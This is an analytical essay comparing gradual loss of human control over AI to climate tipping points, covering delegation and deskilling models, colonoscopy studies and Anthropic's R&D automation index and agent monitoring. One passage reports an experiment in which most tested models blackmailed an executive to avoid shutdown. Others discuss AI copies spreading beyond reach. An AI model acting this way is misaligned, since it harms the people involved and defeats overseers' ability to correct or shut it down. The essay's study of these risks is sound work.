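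Control also exists at several levels, and losing it at one level can leave higher goals within reach. Chin and colleagues use the *Titanic* as an example. The ship could have stayed afloat with four of its watertight compartments flooded, but the iceberg opened five. Even then, with enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, the passengers would probably have reached New York alive, though late and without their luggage. People often regain control once they fix the fault, as when a driver recovers from a skid on a wet road. But if the skid kills the driver, a low-level loss of control has permanently ended every higher goal.

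The retail firm that buys, hires and invests through AI is still in control in this sense if it wants profit and earns it, because it has lost a skill but not its higher goal. It is no longer in control when it wants something else, such as buying from local growers, and finds that its AI cannot do it and nobody on the staff knows how. For gradual delegation, the ability to change goals is therefore the most revealing of the four requirements, because a firm or a society may go years without needing it. The definition works less well when the goals have drifted. Chin and colleagues count it as a failure when worse goals displace good ones, but somebody has to judge which goals are worse, and AI may have influenced that person too.

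Stix and colleagues classify losses of control by their severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and by their persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios, only 12 of which were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost. They call events that cost less than about $1.4 billion "deviations", using a threshold adapted from an American government one for national-level events. "Bounded" losses of control cost more and are difficult but possible to contain, while "strict" ones are permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

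Persistence in this sense differs from irreversibility. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall, without standing the fallen ones back up. An accident that engineers stopped within an hour would have low persistence even if it destroyed the only copy of an archive.

Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both severity and persistence, so every scenario scores equally on the two. Their graph therefore could not show a loss that was mild for each person but very hard to interrupt, which is how gradual disempowerment might look for decades. They leave out human disempowerment because it is too uncertain. Economic cost would be a poor guide to it anyway, since the economy might be growing quickly while it happened. They acknowledge that cost is an imperfect measure and mention health and wellbeing as alternatives, but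 these would also miss the loss for as long as people remained healthy and content.

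## Mathematical models of delegation and loss of skill

Loss of skill is easier to measure and put into equations than the other mechanisms that could keep people from taking work back from AI. People who hand work to AI practise less and get worse at it. As their skill declines, the AI looks better by comparison, so they hand over more.

### How a small difference in delegation grows

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model one person who faces many similar tasks, such as homework problems. The person's skill *s* runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible performance. They delegate a share *p* of the tasks to an AI whose own skill is *a*. Skill changes at the rate

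d*s*/d*t* = *s*(1 − *s*)[(1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) − Δ*ps*]

The first term in the square brackets is learning. It is larger when the person does more of the tasks alone and when they still make mistakes to learn from. The second term is decay through disuse, which is larger when they delegate more and have more skill to lose. The number Δ sets the strength of decay relative to learning, and the factor *s*(1 − *s*) keeps skill between 0 and 1. Delegation changes at the rate

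d*p*/d*t* = κ*p*(1 − *p*)[(1 − *s*)² − (1 − *a*)²]

Here (1 − *s*)² measures how badly the person does the tasks, and (1 − *a*)² how badly the AI does them. Delegation rises while the AI does the tasks better than the person and falls while it does them worse. The number κ sets how fast people adjust.

This system has two stable outcomes. In one the person has full skill and delegates nothing, and in the other they have no skill and delegate everything. The two rates are also both zero at a point in between, where the person is exactly as skilled as the AI and delegates the share

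*p* = (1 − *a*)/(1 − *a* + Δ*a*)

This point is a saddle, like the top of a mountain pass, where the ground rises on two sides and falls on the other two. With Δ = 2, the saddle lies at 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third delegation, when the AI's skill is 0.5, and at 0.2/(0.2 + 1.6), or about 11%, when the AI's skill is 0.8. A line through the saddle separates the two basins of attraction. People who start below the line, with less delegation for their level of skill, end up with full skill, and people who start above it lose theirs.

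For example, suppose two learners have skill 0.4 and the AI has skill 0.5, with κ set to 3. One learner starts by delegating 20% of the tasks and the other 30%. Both improve at first, but because the AI is still better than either, both delegate more. The first learner is delegating about 25% of the tasks when their skill catches up with the AI's. After that they do better alone, so they delegate less and less and keep improving. The second learner's skill peaks at about 0.43, when they delegate 40% of the tasks, and then falls towards zero.

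A better AI moves the line down. Someone with skill 0.7 who delegates 20% of their tasks will keep their skill if the AI's skill is 0.5, but lose it if the AI's skill is 0.8. Huang and Vishnoi prove that for every starting point with some skill and some delegation, there is an AI good enough to make the person lose their skill. Unlike in the fold model, the good outcome does not disappear as the AI improves, unless the AI becomes perfect.

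The benefits of using AI also hide the loss of skill for a while. At first, the second learner gets better results by delegating 30% of the tasks than by working alone. If the AI's skill is 0.5, a learner who starts at the same skill and never uses AI catches up after about 0.7 units of the model's time and does better from then on. If the AI's skill is 0.8, catching up takes about 5.1 units. Users of a better AI can therefore go longer believing that it has only helped them.

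### The claimed threshold at 0.85

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, describe the same loop for a whole population. They claim that it has a critical level of AI capability, beyond which people's own capability collapses and dependence becomes practically irreversible. In their equations *H* is human capability, *D* is delegation and *K* is the AI's capability:

d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

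d*D*/d*t* = *D*(1 − *D*)[γ(*K* − *H*) + δ*D*]

The numbers α and β are the rates of learning and forgetting, γ is how strongly people respond to the AI's advantage, and δ is the social pressure to delegate when others do. The number ε, set to 0.01, lets people relearn after reaching zero capability, where they would otherwise stay. As long as *K* is below 1, the equations have the same two stable outcomes as Huang and Vishnoi's. Full capability without delegation stops being stable only when *K* reaches 1.

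The threshold of 0.85 comes from a simulation of 100 people whose learning and delegation vary at random. Park and colleagues ran it for 200 steps, 50 times at each of 50 values of *K*. Average capability stayed above 0.8 when *K* was below 0.8, and fell to 0.59 at *K* = 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.045 at 0.95. They attribute the gap between 0.85 and 1 to chance, which pushes some people across the boundary between the basins early, just as random weather can tip a climate system before the average forcing reaches its threshold.

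The result also depends on where people start. The simulated people all start with a capability of about 0.8 and delegate about 10% of their tasks. From that point, with the same rates and no randomness, the two equations lead to full capability if *K* is 0.7 and to complete dependence if *K* is 0.8. Someone who starts with a capability of 0.95 and delegates 2% keeps their capability even if *K* is 0.9. The simulation's threshold is slightly higher than the equations' for the same starting point, perhaps because the simulation also limits AI to 70% of tasks, which the equations do not. When Park and colleagues varied the other assumptions, the threshold moved between about 0.82 and 0.93. The value of 0.85 therefore applies to this simulated population, and a more skilled or more cautious one would have a higher threshold.

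Park and colleagues estimate *K* for real AI systems by dividing the systems' test scores by those of human experts. They average the results for general knowledge, programming, medical licensing and the bar exam. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, scores 0.57. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scores 0.86, or 0.83 if its disputed bar exam result was lower than first reported. The models from 2024 and 2025 score between 0.94 and 0.96. If the threshold and these scores were both right, the world would have passed the critical point in 2023 or soon afterwards.

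Later experience can't confirm or refute this, because the simulation's steps have no stated duration. Test scores also tend to exaggerate how well AI does real work, so Park and colleagues treat their values of *K* as upper bounds. They call the threshold a hypothesis derived from the model.

### Whether practice restores the skill

The two models can also show what happens if people lose a skill and somebody then makes them practise it.

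In Huang and Vishnoi's model, suppose an outside rule fixes the share of tasks that people delegate. Only the first equation then matters, and it has a single stable level of skill,

*s* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p* + Δ*p*)

If Δ is 2, skill settles at about 0.67 for people who must do 80% of the tasks themselves and 0.33 for people who must do half. They reach that level from any starting skill above zero, however long they have depended on AI. Park and colleagues' first equation also has exactly one stable level of capability for each fixed level of delegation.

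Park and colleagues nevertheless describe dependence as almost impossible to escape. With AI removed, they put the recovery time at about 1/(αε), which is 2,000 steps for their learning rate of 0.05. They add that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. The figure of 2,000 rests on the speed of learning at zero capability, which is only 0.0005 per step. But learning speeds up as capability returns, and at *H* = 0.1 it is already ten times as fast. Integrating the first equation with *D* = 0 gives the time needed to climb from zero to *H*:

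*t* = ln[(*H* + ε)/(ε(1 − *H*))]/[α(1 + ε)]

For *H* = 0.5 this is about 4.6/α, or 92 steps. Elsewhere in the paper, Park and colleagues give a recovery time of 77.8 steps, which matches the time needed to rise from 0.01 to 0.5 under the equation.

The same kind of calculation shows how long people take to lose a skill when they delegate everything, and to regain it when they delegate nothing. The table uses Δ = 2 for Huang and Vishnoi's model and Park and colleagues' baseline rates for theirs. Each model has its own unit of time, so times can be compared only within a column.

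| Change in skill | Huang and Vishnoi | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from 0.9 to 0.5 | 1.5 | 20 |
| Loss from 0.5 to 0.01 | 51 | 130 |
| Recovery from 0.01 to 0.5 | 5.6 | 78 |
| Recovery from 0.5 to 0.9 | 10 | 43 |

In both models, expert skill is lost quickly and regained slowly, which is a good reason to protect it. But the full recovery from 0.01 to 0.9 takes less time than the full decline, so neither model supports the claim that a decade of delegation would take centuries to undo.

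In both models, the freedom to delegate prevents recovery. An unskilled person who can choose will see that the AI's work is better than their own and delegate again before practice has had time to help. To recover, they have to keep practising until they are at least as good as the AI, and then delegate only a little. The next table shows what this takes in Huang and Vishnoi's model, again with Δ = 2, for someone whose skill has fallen to 0.01.

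| AI skill | Practice time needed to match the AI | Largest share they can then delegate without losing the skill again |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 10 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 27 | 2.6% |
| 0.99 | 108 | 0.5% |

If the AI is perfect, no temporary rule requiring practice is enough, because people start to delegate again as soon as it ends. The same happens in Park and colleagues' model when *K* is 1 or more. A permanent rule would still work in either model, since it fixes the level of delegation whatever the AI can do.

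People could also make delegation less attractive. Huang and Vishnoi add a fixed penalty to every delegated task, which might represent extra paperwork or a personal commitment to practise. With an AI of skill 0.8, a penalty of 0.21 on their scale of errors makes people behave as if its skill were 0.5, which moves the saddle from 11% back up to one third. They also consider a teacher who detects AI-written work some of the time and marks it more harshly. If the teacher catches half of it, the AI of skill 0.8 becomes as tempting as one of skill about 0.65.

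Park and colleagues simulate rules that require people to do some tasks without AI, with *K* at 0.9. Requiring 20% of tasks to be done without AI raises average capability by 92%, but only from 0.159 to 0.305. Raising it above half of full capability takes a requirement of 40%. Unplanned AI failures also raise capability, which settles at 0.35 if the AI is unavailable a quarter of the time, compared with 0.13 if it never fails.

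### What the experiments measured

Both models rely on the claim that people who use AI get worse at working without it. Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this on high school mathematics students. Park and colleagues report that students who had unrestricted access to GPT-4 in four 90-minute sessions later scored 17% lower than a control group on an exam without AI. Students whose version of the AI gave hints without direct answers showed no such drop, which fits the models because hints leave most of the practice to the student. But the comparison is with other students, so part of the 17% may be mathematics that the AI users never learned, whereas Park and colleagues treat all of it as forgetting.

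Colonoscopy offers a better test, because experienced doctors already have the skill they might lose. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system to point out possible growths on the screen. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system's introduction and in the three months after. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 19 experienced doctors performed 1,443 of these procedures. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

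The *International AI Safety Report 2026* appears to report the same result as a 6% decline. The share of patients in whom the doctors found adenomas fell by six percentage points, or about a fifth. The Hospitalist reports that every doctor in the study had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and that the fall was larger in centres that started with higher detection rates.

However, nobody assigned the doctors or patients at random, so the mix of patients, the season or some other change at the centres could explain part of the fall. Three months is also too short to show whether the fall would continue, stop or reverse.

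A newer trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after AI use. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres, because Norway's registry records this without a laboratory test. The seven less experienced doctors found such polyps in 31.9% of procedures before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. After adjustment for differences between patients, the rates before and after AI were no different. The six experienced doctors stayed close to 28% throughout.

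The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The experienced Norwegian doctors got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may never have come to rely on it, and in both models people don't lose a skill that they keep using. Pedersen and colleagues also averaged over the whole period after the AI was removed, which could have hidden a brief dip that ended once the doctors were practising unaided again. The numbers were small, with three of the less experienced doctors doing 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a fall of about five percentage points. The trial makes a large, lasting loss of skill less likely but doesn't rule out a smaller or shorter one.

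Park and colleagues derive their forgetting rates from these studies. For colonoscopy, they use the Polish fall of 21% over 12 weeks to calculate a rate of −ln(1 − 0.21)/12, or about 0.02 per week. They do the same for the students, people who navigate by satellite, and airline pilots who rely on the autopilot. Each case has one observed decline and one adjustable rate, so the model would fit perfectly even if it were wrong, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. The figure for pilots is especially rough because 38% of them failed a test of awareness, and they count this as a 38% loss of capability in the average pilot.

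Park and colleagues also fitted their first equation to school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet use as a proxy for delegation. With three adjustable parameters, the equation accounts for about 95% of the variation in 102 scores. Almost all of these scores date from before chatbots, though, and many other things changed in schools over those two decades. Park and colleagues concede that the data cannot establish a cause, and that the evidence so far supports their rates of forgetting but not the existence of two stable outcomes or a threshold.

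Huang and Vishnoi did not calibrate their model, and the data in their worked example are invented, but they describe how others could test the model. Researchers would follow people over many rounds of similar tasks, record how much each person delegates, and regularly give them randomly chosen tasks to do without AI. If the model is right, people who start on opposite sides of the line should diverge. A short period of compulsory practice early on should keep some people near the line from losing their skill, and a better AI should push more people over it. The mechanism would be in doubt if early reliance on AI made no difference to later skill among people who started out equally skilled.

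### From one person's skill to a society's control

Some of the models' bleakest results depend on assumptions that are easy to relax. In the main version of Huang and Vishnoi's model, people who delegate everything lose all their skill because they learn nothing from the AI's work. In another version, people who study what the AI produces move towards its level of skill. If they learn this way at half the rate at which skill decays, and the AI's skill is 0.8, someone who delegates everything keeps a skill of about 0.27. The model still has two outcomes, but the worse one is less severe.

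Societies can also train new people. In one set of Park and colleagues' simulations, 2% of the population is replaced at every step, but newcomers arrive with the average capability of everyone else, as if schools could teach only what the average adult still knows. If newcomers instead always arrived with a capability of 0.5, then with Park and colleagues' forgetting rate of 0.03 the average would settle at 0.2 even if people delegated every task. They ran a version with newcomers at 0.5 and found that the population still became dependent, though more slowly. How much skill a society could rebuild would depend on whether its schools, textbooks and examiners had kept their standards.

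An average also doesn't show how skill is distributed. An average capability of 0.3 could mean that everyone is at 0.3, or that three people in ten are fully capable and the rest have no skill. In the second case, the capable people could teach the others. In Park and colleagues' simulation, some people stay highly capable while the average falls. Their equations treat everyone as identical, which is why they predict much larger losses than the simulation does.

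Skill is also only one part of control. A hospital whose doctors have become worse at finding polyps can still switch the AI off and accept worse results for a while so that they can practise, but the port in the earlier example could not operate without its AI even if all its planners returned. Neither model includes this kind of dependence, or pressure from competitors.

Both models also leave out anyone with the authority to decide how much people delegate. For example, the United States Federal Aviation Administration recommends that pilots fly by hand more often during quiet parts of a flight. In the models, this amounts to lowering *p* or *D* from outside, and it works whatever the pilots would have chosen. But an employer who requires staff to use AI for everything raises delegation in the same way, and those staff would lose their skills even if they wanted to keep practising.

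## Whether the two kinds of irreversibility have the same structure

The models of lost skill describe one person, or a simulated population of 100. The comparison with climate makes a claim about whole societies, and five premises spell it out:

1. Delegation to AI rises by small steps, each of which makes sense to whoever takes it.
2. Past some level, delegation sustains itself.
3. Removing the original cause then does not restore human control.
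4. Nobody can locate that level beforehand.
5. Restraint therefore has to come before proof that the level is near.

The same description fits Greenland fairly well if warming replaces delegation and ice replaces control, although models disagree about how much of the lost ice would grow back. Applying it to AI requires deciding what counts as the forcing. For Greenland, the forcing is greenhouse gas, which comes from outside the ice sheet. For delegation, it is whatever makes handing work to AI attractive, such as AI's price, its quality and its existing use by competitors. The state of the system is the share of decisions people have handed over, together with their remaining ability to make those decisions themselves.

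### Small and sensible steps

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could lose control over AI merely because individuals and institutions follow their own incentives. Emissions grew in the same way. People who drive to work don't intend to melt an ice sheet, and one car has no measurable effect on it.

In both cases, other people bear part of the harm. The retail firm that stops training buyers saves money and leaves other firms with fewer experienced buyers to hire. A driver bears almost none of the harm from their own exhaust, but the firm loses the skill itself, which gives it some reason to be careful.

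The steps also add up differently. Much of the carbon dioxide from a year's driving stays in the air for centuries, even if the driving stops. When a firm stops delegating a task to AI, that delegation is gone at once, but its staff have still lost skills and other firms have still built routines around the AI.

Some steps are large, however. If a minister decides that AI will assess every benefit claim, people can see and contest the decision. But such a decision is easier to make if the ministry has already used AI to sort claims, draft letters and flag suspected fraud. The premise requires only that no step looks like the one that gives up control, which seems likely for most steps. The comparison with emissions is weaker for steps that are large and public.

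### Whether delegation sustains itself

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects to this premise. He argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and that in their scenarios society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition.

He expects opposition because people resisted earlier technologies. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the people whose jobs AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than weavers were. Psychologists have found that people who feel they are losing a freedom often try to regain it.

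Forecasts can also change the outcome. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because depositors rush to withdraw their money. A forecast that people will lose control to AI could have the opposite effect by prompting people to prevent it. Jedlička calls it a "social singularity" when the expectation of advanced AI provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect its development. An ice sheet does not react to forecasts, but the people whose emissions warm it can.

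Both sides can accept the reinforcing loops and still disagree about whether the brakes on them are strong enough. Suppose, using invented numbers because nobody has measured the real ones, that every extra percentage point of delegated decisions leads to another 1.2 points through lost skill and pressure on competitors. On its own, this loop would run away. If strikes, new rules and customers' refusals undo 0.5 points for every point gained, the net loop gain is 0.7, and an initial rise of one point ends at 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 points. If something weakens these brakes from 0.5 to 0.1, the net gain is 1.1 and delegation keeps growing.

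The charge that Kulveit and colleagues left out brakes is only partly fair. They discuss the hope that the economy, the state and culture will keep one another in check, but doubt it because trouble can spread between these systems and because using one to restrain another shifts the burden. For example, a state that protects its citizens from manipulative AI content gains a say in what they read, and giving voters more power over the state would leave it more exposed to whatever shapes their opinions. The same incentives to use AI also act on all three systems.

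The brakes could fail for these reasons, but it isn't certain that they will. When people apply them matters more, because many brakes work only while somebody needs the people who resist. The screenwriters won limits on AI in their contract when studios could not do without them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that autocratic rulers in South Korea and Taiwan invested in education because they needed an educated workforce, and that this helped bring democracy within two generations. As delegation to AI spreads, more people have a reason to resist, but each has less to withhold. Similarly, in the cubic model of a threshold, the loop gain reaches one because the opposing push weakens as the forcing grows.

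An early backlash could therefore succeed where the same backlash twenty years later would fail. Jedlička accepts that the world could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest breaks out, apparently from nowhere. He also concedes that machine-breaking often had little lasting effect, and that a revolt the authorities suppress can strengthen the order it attacked.

Competition can weaken the brakes as well. MacInnes and colleagues (2024), whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, argue that between rival states "what is effective becomes mandatory", whether or not it is good for people. Companies face a similar problem. The AI company Anthropic argues that one laboratory pausing alone would only change who leads, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In September 2026 several heads of AI companies called for slower development. Within days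 of that call, President Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax" and rejected new rules, as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

Countries also differ in how they use AI. Jedlička expects the European Union, with its strong protection for workers, to absorb the shock better than the United States, and notes that the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI. He therefore doubts that disempowerment would be global. A country that delegates less to AI may fall behind economically, but it would keep trained people and working institutions that other countries could later relearn from.

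Jedlička's critique shows that a self-sustaining slide is not the natural result of current trends, because people will push back, but it leaves open whether they will push back hard enough or in time. The premise holds under some conditions, and nobody knows how likely those conditions are.

### Six mechanisms and the three properties of tipping

"Delegation" covers several mechanisms that may behave differently. Abrams and colleagues recommend judging how strongly a system shows each property of a tipping point (self-reinforcing feedback, threshold behaviour and persistence), instead of asking only whether it counts as one. The table does this for the six mechanisms that could keep people from taking decisions back from AI.

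| Mechanism | Self-reinforcing feedback | Threshold | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | Strong, because less practice makes the AI look better | Present in models, never measured | Moderate, since enforced practice restores the skill in models |
| Entangled infrastructure | Strong, because demand grows to match what AI can supply | Clear in principle | Strong, unless another system can take over |
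| Competition | Strong, because each firm that drops human review puts pressure on the rest | Clear for a single firm | Weak on its own, because the pressure ends with the competition |
| Governments that no longer need citizens | Plausible, because people who lose some rights find the others harder to defend | Plausible | Strong |
| Damaged judgement | Plausible, because people who rely on AI for news are less able to question it | None identified | Unknown |
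| Copies out of reach | Strong, if copies can pay for more copies | Sharp | Very strong while any copy survives |

The threshold is easiest to define for AI copies that spread without permission. It is a loop gain of one, where the gain is the average number of new copies that each copy makes before somebody deletes it. If ten copies make eight, those eight make about six, and the copies eventually die out, but if ten make twelve, the number grows until something else limits it. The same arithmetic describes an epidemic. Better detection would lower the gain, so defenders could aim to keep it below one. The real gain is unknown, though, because the released agent that Hendrycks and colleagues describe is hypothetical.

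For infrastructure, the threshold is the point at which people could no longer meet essential demand without AI. In the earlier example, human planners could handle 200 containers an hour. If the region needs 150 to feed itself, the port can still switch off the AI and accept shortages of less important goods. If the region grows until it needs 300, switching off the AI would cause food shortages. The port's managers could estimate the planners' capacity and the region's essential demand today, and could raise the threshold by training more planners.

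Competition has a threshold for each firm. In the haulage example, a firm that keeps its reviewers loses money if the price falls below 97. Competition by itself lacks persistence, and it matters mainly because it can keep firms delegating until they have lost skills or become entangled.

Loss of political influence has the closest historical parallel. Abrams and colleagues count democratic collapse as an example of tipping, in which breakdowns spread from one institution to another, regimes change rapidly, and recovery requires people to rebuild the institutions. AI might make such a collapse harder to reverse, but the evidence comes from regimes that still depended on human police and officials.

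Damaged judgement fits the pattern least well, because no one has identified a threshold or shown that the damage would outlast its cause. On present evidence, it is better treated as something that would make the other mechanisms worse.

### Whether control returns when the cause goes

In the simulations of West Antarctica, researchers cut the forcing back to its old level, but the ice sheet did not regain its present form.

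With AI, people may instead lose the ability to cut the forcing. The cubic model can represent this if the lower state stands for human control and the upper one for dependence on AI. After a jump to the upper state, the system returns only if *F* falls to about −0.385. Suppose people could once lower *F* to −1 through laws, taxes on AI and agreements between competitors. After the jump, the companies that profit from AI have more influence, so people can lower *F* only to −0.2. The system then stays in the upper state, at 0.88, even though lowering *F* to −0.4 would still bring it back.

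Control could be lost in this way even without hysteresis. If delegation simply rose and fell with the forcing, it would still stay high as long as nobody could lower the forcing. Evidence that hospitals and firms recover their skills whenever they go back to practising would therefore weaken the case for hysteresis, but it would leave open whether they could go back.

Some effects of delegation might also outlast their cause. Unemployment sometimes stays high after a recession ends, which Abrams and colleagues give as an example of hysteresis. If AI became more expensive, firms might similarly be slow to rehire the people they had replaced, who would by then have other jobs or outdated skills.

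A loss of political will has little in common with the physics of an ice sheet, but climate change also has a social side. An economy that runs on coal, oil and gas has power stations that are already paid for, along with supply chains, habits and institutions that depend on those fuels. According to Abrams and colleagues, these can keep the economy on fossil fuels even after renewable energy has become the better choice. People could cut emissions, but those who would have to do it are often unwilling or unable to act alone. The climate problem thus has two linked parts, an economy that is hard to change and ice that may not come back, and delegation to AI resembles the economy.

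This likeness is partly reassuring. Cities can escape the infrastructure they inherited, though usually over decades, as they replace what wears out. Self-reinforcing feedback can also help people leave an old state. More electric cars make it worthwhile to build more chargers, and more chargers persuade more people to buy electric cars. Larger factories also make batteries cheaper. If dependence on AI is like dependence on oil, a society might need decades to reduce it, whereas an ice sheet needs millennia to regrow.

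A society that runs on oil still has voters, engineers and courts that can work on replacing the oil, while one that has delegated too much to AI may have lost some of the abilities it would need to delegate less. Ownership may not preserve influence either. Millidge (2025), whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, recalls that England's landed aristocracy started the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. His example also shows that a lasting shift of power can be welcome, since few people today want to restore the aristocracy's position.

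In other cases, people who unanimously wanted to stop an AI system might still fail because it resisted, or because its copies were on computers they could not find. The company director and AI investor Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, describes an experiment in which Anthropic placed sixteen leading AI models in a simulated company. The models learned that they might be shut down and had access to personal information about the executive responsible. Most tried to blackmail the executive. The experiment shows that a model can try to prevent its own shutdown without anyone telling it to. Because the researchers staged the situation, it does not show how often models would do this in ordinary use, or whether they could succeed against people who were watching for it.

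Chatonsky calls the loss of control over AI irreversible "in a stronger sense than even severe climate change". This could be true for AI that resists or hides, because nobody could undo the loss and the AI might work to keep it that way. For most of the other mechanisms, the claim is exaggerated. For example, a rule that bound every competitor would end a race between firms, but a rule like that would not restore the Greenland ice sheet.

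### Locating the level

Climate scientists have estimated a range for the Greenland ice sheet's tipping threshold, and they know how to narrow it. They can use equations to model how ice flows and melts, check the results against ice cores and old shorelines, and observe the ice sheet by satellite. For AI, nobody has comparable equations or a record of earlier societies that delegated their decisions to machines. Early-warning signals for loss of control would require a long record of how quickly human control recovers from small disturbances, and such signals are disputed even for the Atlantic overturning circulation.

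There is no agreed measure of human control over AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* gives an example of how measurement helped arms control. A treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned the SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Experts built a detector that told the two apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off, and inspectors on both sides could trust the reading. There is not yet a test for AI systems that all experts would accept as proof of safety.

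Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human disempowerment directly. For the economy, they would count AI's share of output separately from those of labour and capital. They would also track the fraction of major company decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they would measure how common and how deep people's relationships with AI are. For politics, they would track how complex laws become, how far AI takes part in courts, policy and security forces, and whether elections and other democratic procedures still affect outcomes. They would also track AI's involvement in lobbying, which turns economic power into political power.

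Each of these indicators would be useful to know, but none comes with a danger level. Kulveit and colleagues admit that there is often no outside reference point for judging how well an institution serves people. Some indicators could also mislead. Laws can become more complicated for reasons unrelated to AI, and wages could give false comfort. In a simple simulation in the paper, wages rise as AI takes over more tasks until shortly before they collapse, and the collapse comes before automation is complete.

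The most detailed published figures cover only the development of AI itself. In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its research and development its Claude models perform. The index uses a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research organisation, from level 0, where AI takes no part, to level 5, where AI works with no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

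According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index by collecting about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including staff messages, and sorting them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then researched how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

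The main weakness is that Anthropic used Claude to measure Claude's own work. If Claude tends to overstate or understate its part, the index will too, and a second copy of Claude may share that tendency. Surveying staff would not necessarily be more accurate. METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also warns that AI could substantially speed up AI development before automation is complete. Level 5, the top of the scale, is therefore not a threshold, and a reading of zero there is not a sign of safety.

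The index also measures delegation but not control. A company could report 26% whether its staff could resume every task tomorrow or had forgotten how. Other figures from Anthropic come somewhat closer to measuring control. In August about 30,000 AI agents were at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or more than 20,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review and passes about 50 of them to people. Staff also supervise the agents they use, but the monitoring is largely automated.

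Around 6% of the computing power for AI research and development went to safety work in a sample week in July. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic qualified this figure by noting that safety research can take a lot of time without using much computing power.

People outside the companies have less to go on. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks show a lot about what AI can do but not how much it speeds up AI development. The evidence for that is inside the companies, and *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, says outsiders' access to it depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. It adds that extreme scenarios, in which AI rapidly improves itself, may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a wider set of measures,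 including the share of research spending that goes to capital, but warns that existing data may not show whether people's ability to oversee the work is keeping pace. According to The Next Web, the time people need to review code is already the bottleneck at Anthropic.

Organisations could measure their control better by trying to use it. A hospital could have its doctors work without AI for a week each year, compare their results with the year before, and time how long they took to return to normal. A port could run manually for a day. These drills would cost money and might put patients or cargo at some risk, so organisations would have to time them carefully. But a series of drills would provide a record of recovery over time, which nobody now has.

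The premise that nobody can locate the threshold is therefore true of society as a whole but less true of its parts. Managers can compare essential demand with the capacity to meet it manually, and a computer security team might estimate how fast an unauthorised AI system spreads. There may also be no fixed threshold. Abrams and colleagues judge thresholds in social systems to be the weakest of any they compare, because people can see them coming and act in ways that move them. It is uncertain where Greenland's threshold lies, but for delegation it is also uncertain whether a society-wide threshold exists.

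### Whether restraint has to come before proof

Ignorance of a threshold justifies restraint only if the other premises are likely enough, and the state beyond the threshold is bad enough, to outweigh the downsides of restraint. If ignorance alone were enough, people should have held back from every technology whose spread reinforced itself, including the telephone.

Defenders can reply that proof of irreversibility would come too late, because it would be a failed attempt to reverse the change, for societies and ice sheets alike.

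However, acting before proof requires more trust in the case of AI. People who cut emissions to protect Greenland don't know the exact threshold temperature, but they can rely on physics and several models. People who limit delegation to AI would be acting before anyone had measured the strength of the feedback, let alone the level of delegation at which it becomes self-sustaining. The case for broad limits is therefore weaker than in climate. The case for narrower precautions, such as keeping enough trained staff, is less affected because they are also worth having against ordinary failures.

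### Speed, defenders and other errors

People can delegate work to AI much faster than ice sheets melt. The share of work at Anthropic that Claude led rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, though the company is unusually keen to use it. Abrams and colleagues find that social systems typically tip over months to decades, and the climate over decades to millennia. Only a slow system can survive a long overshoot, so if skills fade within a few years, a society that passes a threshold has only a few years to turn back. However, people notice fast changes sooner, and they may also quickly regain what they lose quickly.

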